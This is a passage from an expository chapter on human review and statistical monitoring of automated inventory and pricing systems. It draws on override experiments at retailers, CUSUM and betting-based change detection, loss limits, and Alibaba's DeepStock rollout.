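The case for review is that people know things the system doesn't. A buyer may have heard this morning that the city has canceled Saturday's parade, which the data doesn't show. People can also stop absurd decisions. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a textbook that automated pricing raised to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny each, costing many small vendors up to £100,000.

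The case against review is that the buyer doesn't know the patterns the system has learned, so the orders that look most wrong to the buyer may include the system's best ones. Suppose that in each of ten weeks the system orders 1,400 umbrellas and the buyer would order 900. In seven of those weeks no more than 900 people want one, and the extra 500 umbrellas cost the shop $500 each week. In the other three, 1,200 people want one, and the larger order saves $2,500 each week ($2,700 of missed sales, less $200 for leftovers). A buyer who cuts all ten orders to 900 will be right seven times but will cost the shop $4,000 overall. The buyer probably won't find out, because in the three weeks when the cut was a mistake, the till shows only that the umbrellas sold out.

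### Merchants at a car-parts chain

Some retailers have tested whether overrides help more than they harm by applying them in randomly chosen stores. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one such experiment at a seller of replacement car parts. The company's software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 parts, the company followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

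The merchants beat the software on parts whose sales were still growing but lost money on mature and declining ones. In most versions of the analysis, their gain per store on a growing part was two and a half to four times their loss on a mature or declining one. They still lost money overall, so growing parts must have been a small minority. A new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which car models are reaching the age when that part fails.

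In a later experiment at a car-parts chain, merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm instead of the algorithm's decision. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so they don't prove that the point of intervention explains the opposite results. But the later design has the advantage that merchants contribute their knowledge of demand while the algorithm still calculates how much to stock.

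Even a knowledgeable reviewer can make a forecast worse. Kesavan and colleagues show why by splitting up the variance of the forecast error after a reviewer has changed the forecast:

variance after review = σₛ² + σᵣ² + 2 × cov(s, r)

Here s is the system's error (forecast minus demand) and r is the reviewer's change. The reviewer's changes add their own variance, σᵣ², to the variance of the final error. They reduce it overall only if the correlation between s and r is below −σᵣ/(2σₛ). If the system's errors and the buyer's changes both have a standard deviation of 100 umbrellas, the correlation must be below −0.5. If the standard deviation of the buyer's changes is 40 instead, the correlation must be below −0.2. At the car-parts chain, the merchants' changes helped, because their own variance added 2,361 to the error variance while their negative correlation with the system's errors removed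 4,130.

The fifth of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year accounted for 97% of the extra profit from merchants' forecast revisions. The revisions slightly reduced profit on some products with lower gross margins, but merchants still revised the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. Revising the forecasts for growing products cut the average squared error by about 60%, while revising those for established products left it almost the same. A company with limited time for review could reasonably spend it on new products and the ones that earn the most.

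### Price overrides at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to set a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Its category managers can override the discount, but only to increase it, and a manager's discount applies in every country at once. Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked some overrides at random.

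To limit the risk, the first experiment covered only the half of the overrides that Zalando predicted would do worst. It included about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers randomized whole groups of close substitutes to limit spillovers. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

The second experiment covered the whole assortment, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The researchers then looked separately at the products for which the company had approved a manager's proposed discount.

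| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worst-ranked half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all overridden products | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, worse-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

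Across the whole assortment, including the many products nobody had overridden, profit fell by 3.6%, which is also not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from about −9% to +2%, so overrides may have added substantially to profit overall, and the experiment does not show that they were harmless or useless.

Blocking overrides raised profit by 237% in the first experiment but by only 10.5% in the worse-ranked half of the second, which corresponds to the first experiment's entire sample. Part of the difference arises because each percentage is the gain divided by the profit the products would otherwise have made. In the first experiment, half the sample would have made a profit and the other half a loss, so the two partly canceled and the divisor was small. The price change was also about twice as large in the first experiment, and the countries and dates differed. A company considering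 blocking its worst overrides should not expect a gain close to 237%.

Using a single discount for all countries was probably the managers' main handicap. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices for the same product varied more from country to country, in line with the algorithm's recommendations. A manager who oversees thousands of products has little time to set 25 prices for each.

Both experiments were too short to show what happened to the unsold clothes. Managers often discount a product because they think the company has too much of it. Blocking the discount may raise profit for two weeks but leave the company with coats it has to sell at a deeper discount in January.

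### Ranking overrides with the forecast they reject

Zalando ranked each override by comparing the forecast profit margin at the manager's price with the forecast margin at the algorithm's price. Both forecasts came from the company's own tools, so the ranking could not account for anything the managers knew that was missing from those tools. Suppose a manager cuts the price of a coat from $100 to $70 because she has seen that the style is going out of fashion. The forecast still shows healthy sales at $100, so the ranking counts her override as a mistake that wastes margin.

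The forecast sometimes favored a manager's price over the algorithm's, even though the algorithm had used the same forecast to look for the best price. The algorithm works within guardrails, such as a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next, and managers can go beyond them. Huelden and colleagues believe this explains why some overrides were so much better than others. If they are right, part of the profit that seems to come from the managers' judgment came from relaxing the guardrails. Zalando could find out how much by loosening them on a random set of products without involving a manager.

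The ranking predicted results. In both experiments, blocking the better-ranked overrides was worse for profit than blocking the others. Zalando chose which overrides to block at random, so the forecast could not have been self-fulfilling. This is good evidence for using the ranking as a filter while the forecast is working.

The filter is most dangerous when the forecast fails. If a faulty data feed doubled the predicted demand for coats, managers who kept discounting them would drop to the bottom of the ranking, and the company would block their corrections when it needed them. Even in normal times, the worse half can include a few excellent overrides that its average hides. The company should therefore let through a random share of the blocked overrides and keep comparing the results.

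### Why managers depart from the system

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied clearance sales at Zara, where software recommended markdowns and a manager in each country made the final decision. The software had raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but after the company introduced it more widely in 2010, managers too often ignored it. Before the software, they had set prices mainly by how many weeks the stock would last, and many apparently still did. In countries where Zara owned the stores, for each extra week needed to clear the stock, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation, and their departures were 10.8% larger.

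Workload had a similar effect. In those countries, managers were 6.8% more likely to depart from the software's prices for each additional price they had to set, perhaps because falling back on their old rule saved effort. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to leave more of the work to the software instead.

Zara tried to change this by displaying the revenue that the software was designed to maximize, but that alone had no significant effect. When the company also gave managers a reference point for judging the figure, the share of recommendations that franchises followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%.

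Other departures reveal a fault in the system. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several studies, including one of store orders by van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in which users departed from an algorithm because it left out relevant costs or incentives. A store manager might move an order from Saturday to Tuesday because nobody has time to unpack boxes on Saturday. The change saves several hours of overtime, but it looks pointless in the system's records because the system doesn't count that cost. In all of these studies, the researchers improved the algorithm once they understood the users' reasons. Making the same override every week wastes a manager's time if an engineer can add the missing cost to the model.

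People also tend to give the system's advice a fixed weight. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which participants averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's in similar proportions whether or not they had extra information. A buyer who always takes the midpoint of 900 and 1,400 will order 1,150, which is too many in the week of the canceled parade and in most other weeks loses half the benefit of the system's forecast. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. A buyer who knows that the system has no events calendar can see that the parade is a reason to override it and that the rain forecast isn't.

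Forbidding all overrides may make people refuse to use the system. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even one that performs better. They have found that this aversion weakens when people can make small changes to the output. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which between 45% and 86% of participants let an algorithm set prices, and significantly more did so when they could override it.

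One compromise is to cap the size of overrides. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, lists limiting judgmental adjustments among the basic principles that many organizations neglect. The variance formula also supports a cap, since small changes need less knowledge to be worthwhile. But a strict cap would block some of the most useful corrections. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. These results concern forecast accuracy, so they don't apply directly to orders set at the 90th percentile. A company could instead let buyers make small changes freely and require a written reason for large ones.

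### Approval without understanding

A reviewer who overrides too little is harder to notice, because an approval doesn't show whether anybody thought about the order. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when the available evidence should have led the reviewer to reject it. It often involves confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested reviewers who knew that a language model was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people answered hard questions on which the model, an early version of GPT-4, was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became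 more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A buyer who looks up the weather to check an order for 1,400 umbrellas may likewise take rain as support for the order and overlook a canceled parade that would reduce demand.

They also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to end up with the right answer. The earlier success may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments that fits this pattern. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed either alone, but when the AI was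 better, adding a person usually made the results worse.

Explanations often make over-reliance worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. In later work with language models, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. In a field experiment on loan applications, reviewers added more value when they treated contradictions in the algorithm's output as a reason to overrule it. A buyer reviewing an order will therefore benefit more from seeing that two weather feeds disagree than from a fluent paragraph explaining that the weekend will be wet.

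Software can also influence the person who is supposed to supervise it. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which sellers chose their own pricing strategies on a dashboard, and the dashboard's design led them to set prices above the competitive level. The paper concludes that the software provider's influence on prices worked through human oversight. Removing the sellers did not solve the problem, since advanced language models that designed the pricing rules alone reached prices as high as those in the human treatment that raised prices most. An auditor should examine the options and defaults on the reviewer's screen as well as the decisions.

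Lumbroso argues that a process which asks only for approval or rejection can be satisfied by somebody who understands nothing about the output. He wants every consequential choice to come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. "Looks fine" contains no such condition. "Approved because the loss can't exceed $500; I would have refused above $2,000" does, and a colleague who reads it can predict what the buyer will do with the next order and check whether that happens. (Lumbroso's own examples come from software projects, and he presents them as illustrations and not as controlled evidence.)

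Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing the reviewers. Their plan is for AI laboratories, where staff now approve large amounts of machine-written code. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, study it without telling the people responsible, and then call them to a meeting at short notice to explain it without help from an AI. The auditors assess what those people understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since, and give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure halts any release that depends on the work until somebody closes the gap in understanding, but it must not count against anyone in a performance review.

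The plan does not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, since nobody in the industry can. An auditor can therefore use it for the umbrella order without asking the buyer why the system recommended another 500 umbrellas. To show that they reviewed the order and didn't just sign it, the buyer should be able to say which data the system reads, how its unusually large orders have turned out in the past, how much money this one could lose and what would have been grounds for refusing it.

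A small number of such audits can reveal a widespread problem. If reviewers fail to understand a share f of what they approve, the chance that n audits of randomly chosen approvals will include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits when f is 25% and 90 when f is 5%.

### A review that produces evidence

Companies can design reviews to also measure what reviewers contribute. They first need a record made before anyone knows the outcome. The buyer should give a forecast before seeing the system's order, because seeing it will influence the buyer's estimate. Asking for a forecast instead of an order also lets the software account for costs when it sets the order. According to the special-issue introduction, a method by Flicker (2025) that converts managers' forecasts into demand distributions beat both the managers' own orders and the algorithms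 in eight experiments.

The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Buyer's forecast, made first | 90th percentile of demand: 900 |
| System's order | 1,400 |
| Override | Cut to 900 |
| Reason | The city has canceled Saturday's parade |
| Would have approved the order if | The parade were going ahead |
| Does the system have this information? | No, it reads no events calendar |
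| Did the company apply the override? | No (random draw) |
| Outcome | Demand of 850; cost of $550, against $50 with the override |

The company should score the buyer and the system by the same measure, which here is the cost of missed sales and leftovers. One delivery is often enough to score both, because if the shop stocks the larger of the two quantities, its records show demand up to that level. If all 1,400 umbrellas sell, an order of 900 would have missed 500 more sales, so the two costs differ by $4,500 whatever the full demand was.

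When the company applies a cut, it can't always tell whether the cut was right. If the shop stocks 900 and has some left over, the cut was right and saved $500. If the 900 sell out, nobody knows how many more the shop could have sold. The company could then score a cut only when it had succeeded, so every buyer who cut orders would have a perfect record. To avoid this, the company can apply a random share of cuts, say four in five, and deliver the system's quantity for the rest. Prices need the same random split whether the reviewer raises or lowers them, because the company never sees what the other price would have earned.

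Some overrides are too important to be decided by chance. If the system orders 14,000 umbrellas, the buyer should always be able to stop the order. The company should set a dollar threshold for these cases in advance and report them separately, since otherwise buyers could protect a favorite override by calling it an emergency.

The record also has to keep the system's original order. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that overrides change the demand data from which an algorithm learns. If a buyer cuts an order to 900 and all 900 sell, a retrained system may also order 900, which will look like proof that the buyer was right.

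Reviewers should see a mixture of flagged and random cases. Suppose software flags 500 of a company's 5,000 orders as unusual. An auditor checks 50 of the flagged orders and finds 10 faults, which suggests about 100 in all. The auditor also checks 50 random orders from the other 4,500 and finds one fault, which suggests another 90. Nearly half of the faults would then be in orders that nobody would normally check. The estimate of 90 is very rough, since the true number could be anywhere from about 16 to 470, but without the random cases the auditor would have no estimate for the unflagged orders. Random cases also keep reviewers from assuming that every order they see is suspicious.

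After some months, the company can ask whether a particular buyer should keep overriding the system. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* addresses this kind of decision. A simple test is to average the difference in cost between the buyer's order and the system's across all scored overrides, and check whether that average differs from zero. If the true average is $40 and the standard deviation is $400, the company needs about 785 overrides for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A buyer who overrides the system ten times a week would take a year and a half to make that many.

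Few companies will want to wait that long, and judging buyers on less evidence would mostly reward luck. Testing 20 buyers separately would also produce false alarms, as testing 20 subgroups does. It makes more sense to pool the buyers and compare kinds of override, such as cuts to new products or increases before holidays. If cuts to mature products lose money across the whole team, the company can stop accepting those cuts and leave buyers free to act where they know more than the system. ExpertTest can help find where that is, since it tests whether the buyers' forecasts contain information missing from the recorded data.

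## Monitoring decisions and limiting what one error can cost

Reviewers see only a small share of a system's orders, and they can't judge all of those well. For the rest, a company can accept decisions that nobody can explain if each one can lose only a limited amount and a fault shows before the losses pile up. The most a fault can cost is then

maximum loss = exposure per decision × decisions per period × detection delay

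Exposure is the most that one decision can lose compared with what the company would otherwise have done. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm that reveals it, measured in the same periods. Suppose a faulty system orders $5,000 of excess stock on each of 200 products every week, and the company finds out after three weeks. It has bought $5,000 × 200 × 3 = $3 million of stock it didn't need. That is the most the fault can cost, and the loss is smaller if the company can sell some of the excess.

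Halving any of the three numbers halves the bound, so the company can work on whichever is cheapest to reduce. Delay is often longer than managers expect. If a faulty umbrella order takes two weeks to show a result, a three-week delay leaves only one week after that to notice the fault. The company should also include the time it takes to act in the delay, because an alarm raised on Friday evening that nobody reads until Monday allows another weekend of orders.

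### What breaks the bound

The formula already assumes that every decision goes wrong, which is very unlikely if errors are independent. But a broken data feed or a turn in the market can affect every product at once. Such correlated errors can also cost more than the formula predicts. One overstocked product fits in a spare corner of the warehouse, but 200 fill the whole building, and the company has to rent more space or sell everything off at deeper discounts. The $5,000 exposure is then too low because it was calculated for one product at a time. A broken feed may also lengthen the delay if the monitoring software reads the same feed.

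The bound also fails for irreversible commitments, because the losses continue after the alarm. If the system signs a one-year supply contract, the exposure is the whole year's purchases, not just the first week's delivery. A price cut that starts a price war can keep costing money after the company restores the old price.

Zillow's home-buying business had both problems, since one wrong market forecast affected every home and the company couldn't return any of them. With 7,400 to 14,700 homes bought before the first results and a loss of about $27,000 (7%) on each, the formula gives a total loss of $200 million to $400 million. The actual write-down in 2021 was $407.9 million, close to the upper figure.

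### A control chart, step by step

To shorten the delay, a company can use a control chart, which tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it moves too far from normal. An ordinary chart tests each result separately, so it can miss a small error that repeats every week. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the errors up. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Ten years later, *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques*, by Harrison and Davies, proposed using it to detect when customer demand had changed or a forecasting system had stopped working well.

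To watch for overstocking, let x be the forecast minus actual demand each week. The running sum is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k)

and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the error the company wants to catch quickly. It pulls the sum back toward zero while the forecasts are right on average, and the sum never goes below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later fault.

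The figures below rescale a worked example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* so that weekly errors have a standard deviation of 100 umbrellas. The allowance is 50 and the threshold is 500. The forecasts are right on average for the first seven weeks and about 130 umbrellas too high from week 8.

| Week | Forecast minus demand | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −196 | 0 |
| 2 | 124 | 74 |
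| 3 | 25 | 49 |
| 4 | 214 | 213 |
| 5 | −95 | 68 |
| 6 | −3 | 15 |
| 7 | 50 | 15 |
| 8 | 195 | 160 |
| 9 | 189 | 299 |
| 10 | 186 | 435 |
| 11 | 114 | 499 |
| 12 | 143 | 592 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fifth week of the fault. An ordinary chart, which signals only when a single error exceeds 300, would have raised no alarm, because the largest error in the table is 214. That error came in week 4, when there was no fault.

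A second sum can watch for forecasts that are too low. It works more slowly because sold-out weeks hide part of the shortfall.

Setting any control chart to give fewer false alarms makes it slower to detect a real change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of periods, such as weeks, before an alarm for charts that detect both increases and decreases.

| Size of the fault | Ordinary chart | CUSUM |
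|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small faults much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so companies often run both charts. One false alarm in 465 weeks is about one every nine years for a single product, but a company that watches 5,000 products would get about 11 every week. By a standard approximation, raising the threshold from 500 to 800 umbrellas would reduce this to about one false alarm every two weeks. Detecting an error of one standard deviation would then take 16 weeks on average instead of 10.

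Charting the average error of several products detects shared faults sooner. If a bad feed makes every forecast 50 umbrellas too high, the chart for one product takes 38 weeks on average to signal. The average error of 25 products has a standard deviation of only 20 if their errors are otherwise independent. The same fault then shifts the average by 2.5 standard deviations, and a chart of the average signals in about three weeks.

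### Tests that stay valid when checked continuously

The CUSUM figures assume that errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a known spread, which may not hold for umbrella demand. Ordinary significance tests are a problem for a manager who checks a dashboard every morning, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, as they do in a live trial. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps testing at the usual 5% threshold and stops at the first significant result will eventually find a difference that isn't there.

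*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. An ordinary test gave at least one false positive in about 35% of the simulations, compared with under 5% for a test designed for continuous checking.

Betting gives a simple way to build such a test. Suppose a system claims that demand will exceed its 90th percentile on only 10% of orders. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim. Each time demand exceeds the percentile, the auditor's money doubles. Each time it doesn't, the money shrinks to 8/9 of what it was. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Nobody can expect to get rich on fair bets, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor plays and however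 often anyone looks. Reaching $20 is therefore grounds for rejecting the claim at the 5% level on any day it happens. If demand really exceeds the percentile on 20% of orders, that takes about 70 orders on average. (Orders that share a storm need a joint bet, or the auditor will count one event many times.)

An auditor who can check the results at any time gets weaker evidence from the same data. In the earlier coverage test, 40 exceedances in 250 independent orders were clear grounds for rejecting the system's claim. In the betting test, the same record would leave the auditor with $19.91, just short of the $20 needed, unless the total had already passed $20 earlier. When *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reanalyzed a survey of 18,021 people about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and the continuously valid ones for 20. Someone also has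 to choose the betting strategy before looking at the data. Despite these drawbacks, a large commercial platform for online experiments adopted the method of Johari and colleagues in January 2015 and offered it to thousands of clients.

After a long good record, this kind of bet is slow to detect a new fault. After 100 orders without an exceedance, the auditor's dollar has shrunk to less than a thousandth of a cent, and a new fault would need a long time to build it up again. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this in much the same way as the CUSUM, by starting the next bet from $1 whenever the money has fallen below that. False alarms will now happen sooner or later, but the method limits how often. With an alarm at $1,000, there will be at least 1,000 orders between false alarms on average, without assuming a bell curve.

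Shin and colleagues demonstrated it on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points, and looked for a change in the average result from a loss of at least one point to a win of more than one point. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

### When the outcome comes too late

None of these methods can react to a result that hasn't arrived. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm on a mental-health classifier whose performance was deteriorating. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, but it never went off during the 20 steps of the simulation when they arrived a month late. A retailer that orders winter coats in March won't know how they sell until the autumn, so it needs early indicators.

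Changes in the inputs are one kind of indicator, since a model may fail on data unlike its training data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection data set, with artificial changes and outcomes hidden for 30 to 180 days. The indicators caught every change that affected the inputs but missed changes that affected only the inputs' relationship to fraud, which no method can detect from inputs alone. Similarly, if a rival opens next door to the umbrella shop, the shop loses customers while the weather and calendar inputs look normal.

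Input checks also produce false alarms. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a check on 22 inputs raised occasional alerts before anything had changed, and the alerts did not track the size of the real change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that if the monitoring software keeps adding new data to the sample it treats as normal, data from after a change gradually makes the new conditions look typical. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but a retailer needs one for each season.

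It is better to find an early sign of the outcome itself. For coats, this could be preorders, page visits or the first two weeks of sales, and for deliveries it could be when a truck passes the first depot. The total value of the system's orders is available even sooner, before any coats arrive. A company shouldn't rely on the model's own confidence for this. Solozobov notes that performance estimates based on a model's predicted probabilities tend to be too optimistic precisely when conditions have changed.

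A few true outcomes can correct an early sign that is biased. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many predicted outcomes with a small number of real ones in a test that stays valid under continuous checking. Suppose early sales of 1,000 coat styles imply an average loss of $400 per style. The company already has final results for 50 of those styles, which lost an average of $700 each when early sales had implied $450. Adding the $250 difference to the $400 estimate corrects it to $650. The 50 styles have to be a random sample. If they were the first to finish selling, they would be the most popular ones, and the correction would be too small.

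### Hard limits

A control chart's expected delay in detecting a fault is an average, and an unlucky run of results can make the actual delay much longer. A company that wants a firm cap on the loss needs limits that apply whether or not anyone has noticed a fault.

| Limit | What it caps | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order for one product | Exposure per decision | The same error on 200 products |
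| Weekly spending above the surrogate model's orders | Exposure across all products | A modest excess every week for a year |
| Total stock of one product | Build-up over time | Goods that go out of fashion |
| Largest price change in a day | One bad price | Many small changes in the same direction |

A system that may cut a price by only 5% a day can still halve it in two weeks, so a daily limit needs to be paired with a limit on how far the price can move from a reference price. In the $3 million example, a limit of $300,000 a week on excess orders would reduce the maximum loss over three weeks to $900,000. The company then has to decide which orders take priority when the limit can't cover them all, because otherwise orders earlier in the file may use it up before the system reaches the umbrellas.

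The limits should run in ordinary software that the learned system can't change, and they shouldn't depend on the data that system uses. For example, a cap of three times the forecast gives no protection if a faulty feed has multiplied the forecast by ten.

Limits also block good decisions. Suppose the stated factors call for 900 umbrellas, the cap is 2,700 and the system orders 5,000 because of a festival. If the system is wrong and only 900 people want an umbrella, the cap saves $2,300 in leftovers. If the system is right, the cap loses 2,300 sales at $9 each, or $20,700. Cutting the order pays only if orders like this one are wrong more than 90% of the time. When the possible losses are this unequal, the company should usually hold the order for a person to review, and reserve automatic cuts for orders large enough to threaten the business. It should also record what each limit blocks,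 because a limit that stops ten orders a week is too tight if a buyer then approves most of them.

### Alibaba's DeepStock

Alibaba has published a detailed account of DeepStock, a learned policy that decides how much to order of all the products the company sells on its own account on Tmall, its online marketplace. The policy uses a neural network that takes up to 190 inputs about a product, such as its category, upcoming promotions and social media trends. It learns by replaying 90-day stretches of history, and is scored on the stockout rate (the share of days that end with the product sold out) and the turnover time (roughly how many days a unit stays in the warehouse).

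Xie and colleagues give the network's decision the form of a base-stock policy:

order = max(target − total existing stock, 0)

The network sets the target as a weighted sum of short- and long-term past demand, short- and long-term forecast demand, and a constant. With invented figures, a target of 1,400 umbrellas might consist of 0.5 × 600 for recent sales, 0.2 × 500 for older sales, 0.8 × 900 for the short-term forecast, 0.3 × 700 for the long-term forecast, and a constant of 70. An auditor can see that the short-term forecast accounts for about half of the target, but not why the network gave that forecast a weight of 0.8 this week, since the weights can change with every order.

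The structure also improved results in a test on past data. Without it, the same learning method left products sold out on an additional 10.1% of days and took 6.1 days longer to turn over stock.

However, subtracting existing stock from a target does not guarantee that stock affects the order. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the network can learn to undo the subtraction, because existing stock is also an input when it sets the target. With 800 umbrellas in stock, it could set a target of 2,200 and order 1,400. With 1,200 in stock, it could raise the target to 2,600 and still order 1,400. An auditor can test for this by rerunning decisions with different stock counts. If 100 more umbrellas in stock reduce the order by about 100, the network is not undoing the subtraction. For their synthetic experiments, Xie and colleagues also set a maximum order size, which no network can undo.

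Alibaba introduced the system in steps and measured it differently each time.

| Period | Products under DeepStock | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | Turnover time 9.53 days shorter, stockout rate 0.83% lower |
| April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the old policies in the same month | Turnover time 1 day shorter (imported) and 2 days shorter (domestic), no distinguishable change in stockouts |
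| July–August 2025 | Imported products | The same months of 2024 | Turnover time 20% shorter, stockouts reportedly not noticeably worse |

By October 2025, DeepStock controlled all of these products, in more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba estimated from the April results that it needed 350 million yuan less stock, assuming a total of 5 billion, which would save about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

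The first result is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Xie and colleagues write that the pilot products were "cherry-picked to be problematic", with much room for improvement. Unusually slow turnover in one period often reflects bad luck as well as bad management, and bad luck tends not to last, so turnover for these products would probably have improved under any policy. This effect is called regression to the mean. Subtracting the change in the other 90% of products does not remove the effect, because nobody chose those products for poor performance. Alibaba could have avoided the problem by listing twice as many troubled products and using DeepStock for a random half.

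The April comparison covers ordinary products, but it sets DeepStock's real results against simulated results for the old policies, so any error in the simulator would appear as a difference between the policies. The last comparison can't separate DeepStock's effect from that of anything else that changed within a year. All three results show a reduction in stock, and together they make a real reduction likely. Its size is much less certain, and Alibaba no longer has a comparison group for measuring it because every product is now on the new system.

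### Staged autonomy

Alibaba's rollout is an example of staged autonomy, in which a system gets more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. A company can use the loss formula to set the size of each stage. If it can afford to lose $300,000, with an exposure of $5,000 an order and a delay of three weeks, it can start with 20 products. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one week, it can extend the system to 60 products without raising the maximum loss.

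Companies usually start with shadow running, then let the system recommend orders that a buyer approves, and finally let it place small orders by itself. A good record at one stage is only partial evidence for the next. While buyers approve every order, they stop some of the bad ones, so the results depend partly on their judgment. The easiest products also tend to come first, so success with umbrellas in ordinary weeks doesn't justify letting the system place the Christmas orders.

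The company should decide beforehand which events, such as a CUSUM alarm or a breach of the spending limit, will send the system back a stage. The return should be automatic, because a manager who has just announced a successful rollout has reasons to explain an alarm away. Going back also requires an older method that still works and people who remember how to run it.

### The case for using only readable models

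DeepStock's structure makes a complicated model somewhat easier to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks companies and governments should go further when the stakes are high and use only models that people can read in full. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it.

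Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate. On tables of meaningful data, such as age or number of past purchases, the difference is often small once the data is well prepared. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, three short rules based on age, sex and prior offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, Rudin expects at least one of them to be simple. People can also find mistakes in a model they can read, which may make it more accurate.

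But readable models are sometimes less accurate. Nobody has written three short rules that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Sales data is closer to the tables Rudin has in mind, so a retailer should at least build the best readable model it can and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using it. In the earlier example, a simple model fitted to demand was off by an average of 140 umbrellas, and the learned system by 110. If errors follow a bell curve and both models report their 90th percentiles correctly, the readable model would cost about $66 more per order, or almost $700,000 a year for 200 products ordered weekly.

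That is a lot to give up for readability when the goods are umbrellas and the company can cap its losses, but it might be worth it for a company that can't detect faults for six months. A company can also combine the two by letting a readable model set a normal order of 900 umbrellas and allowing the learned policy to add at most 500. The company can then lose no more than $500 per order on umbrellas it bought for reasons nobody can explain.

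### Low stakes and continued training

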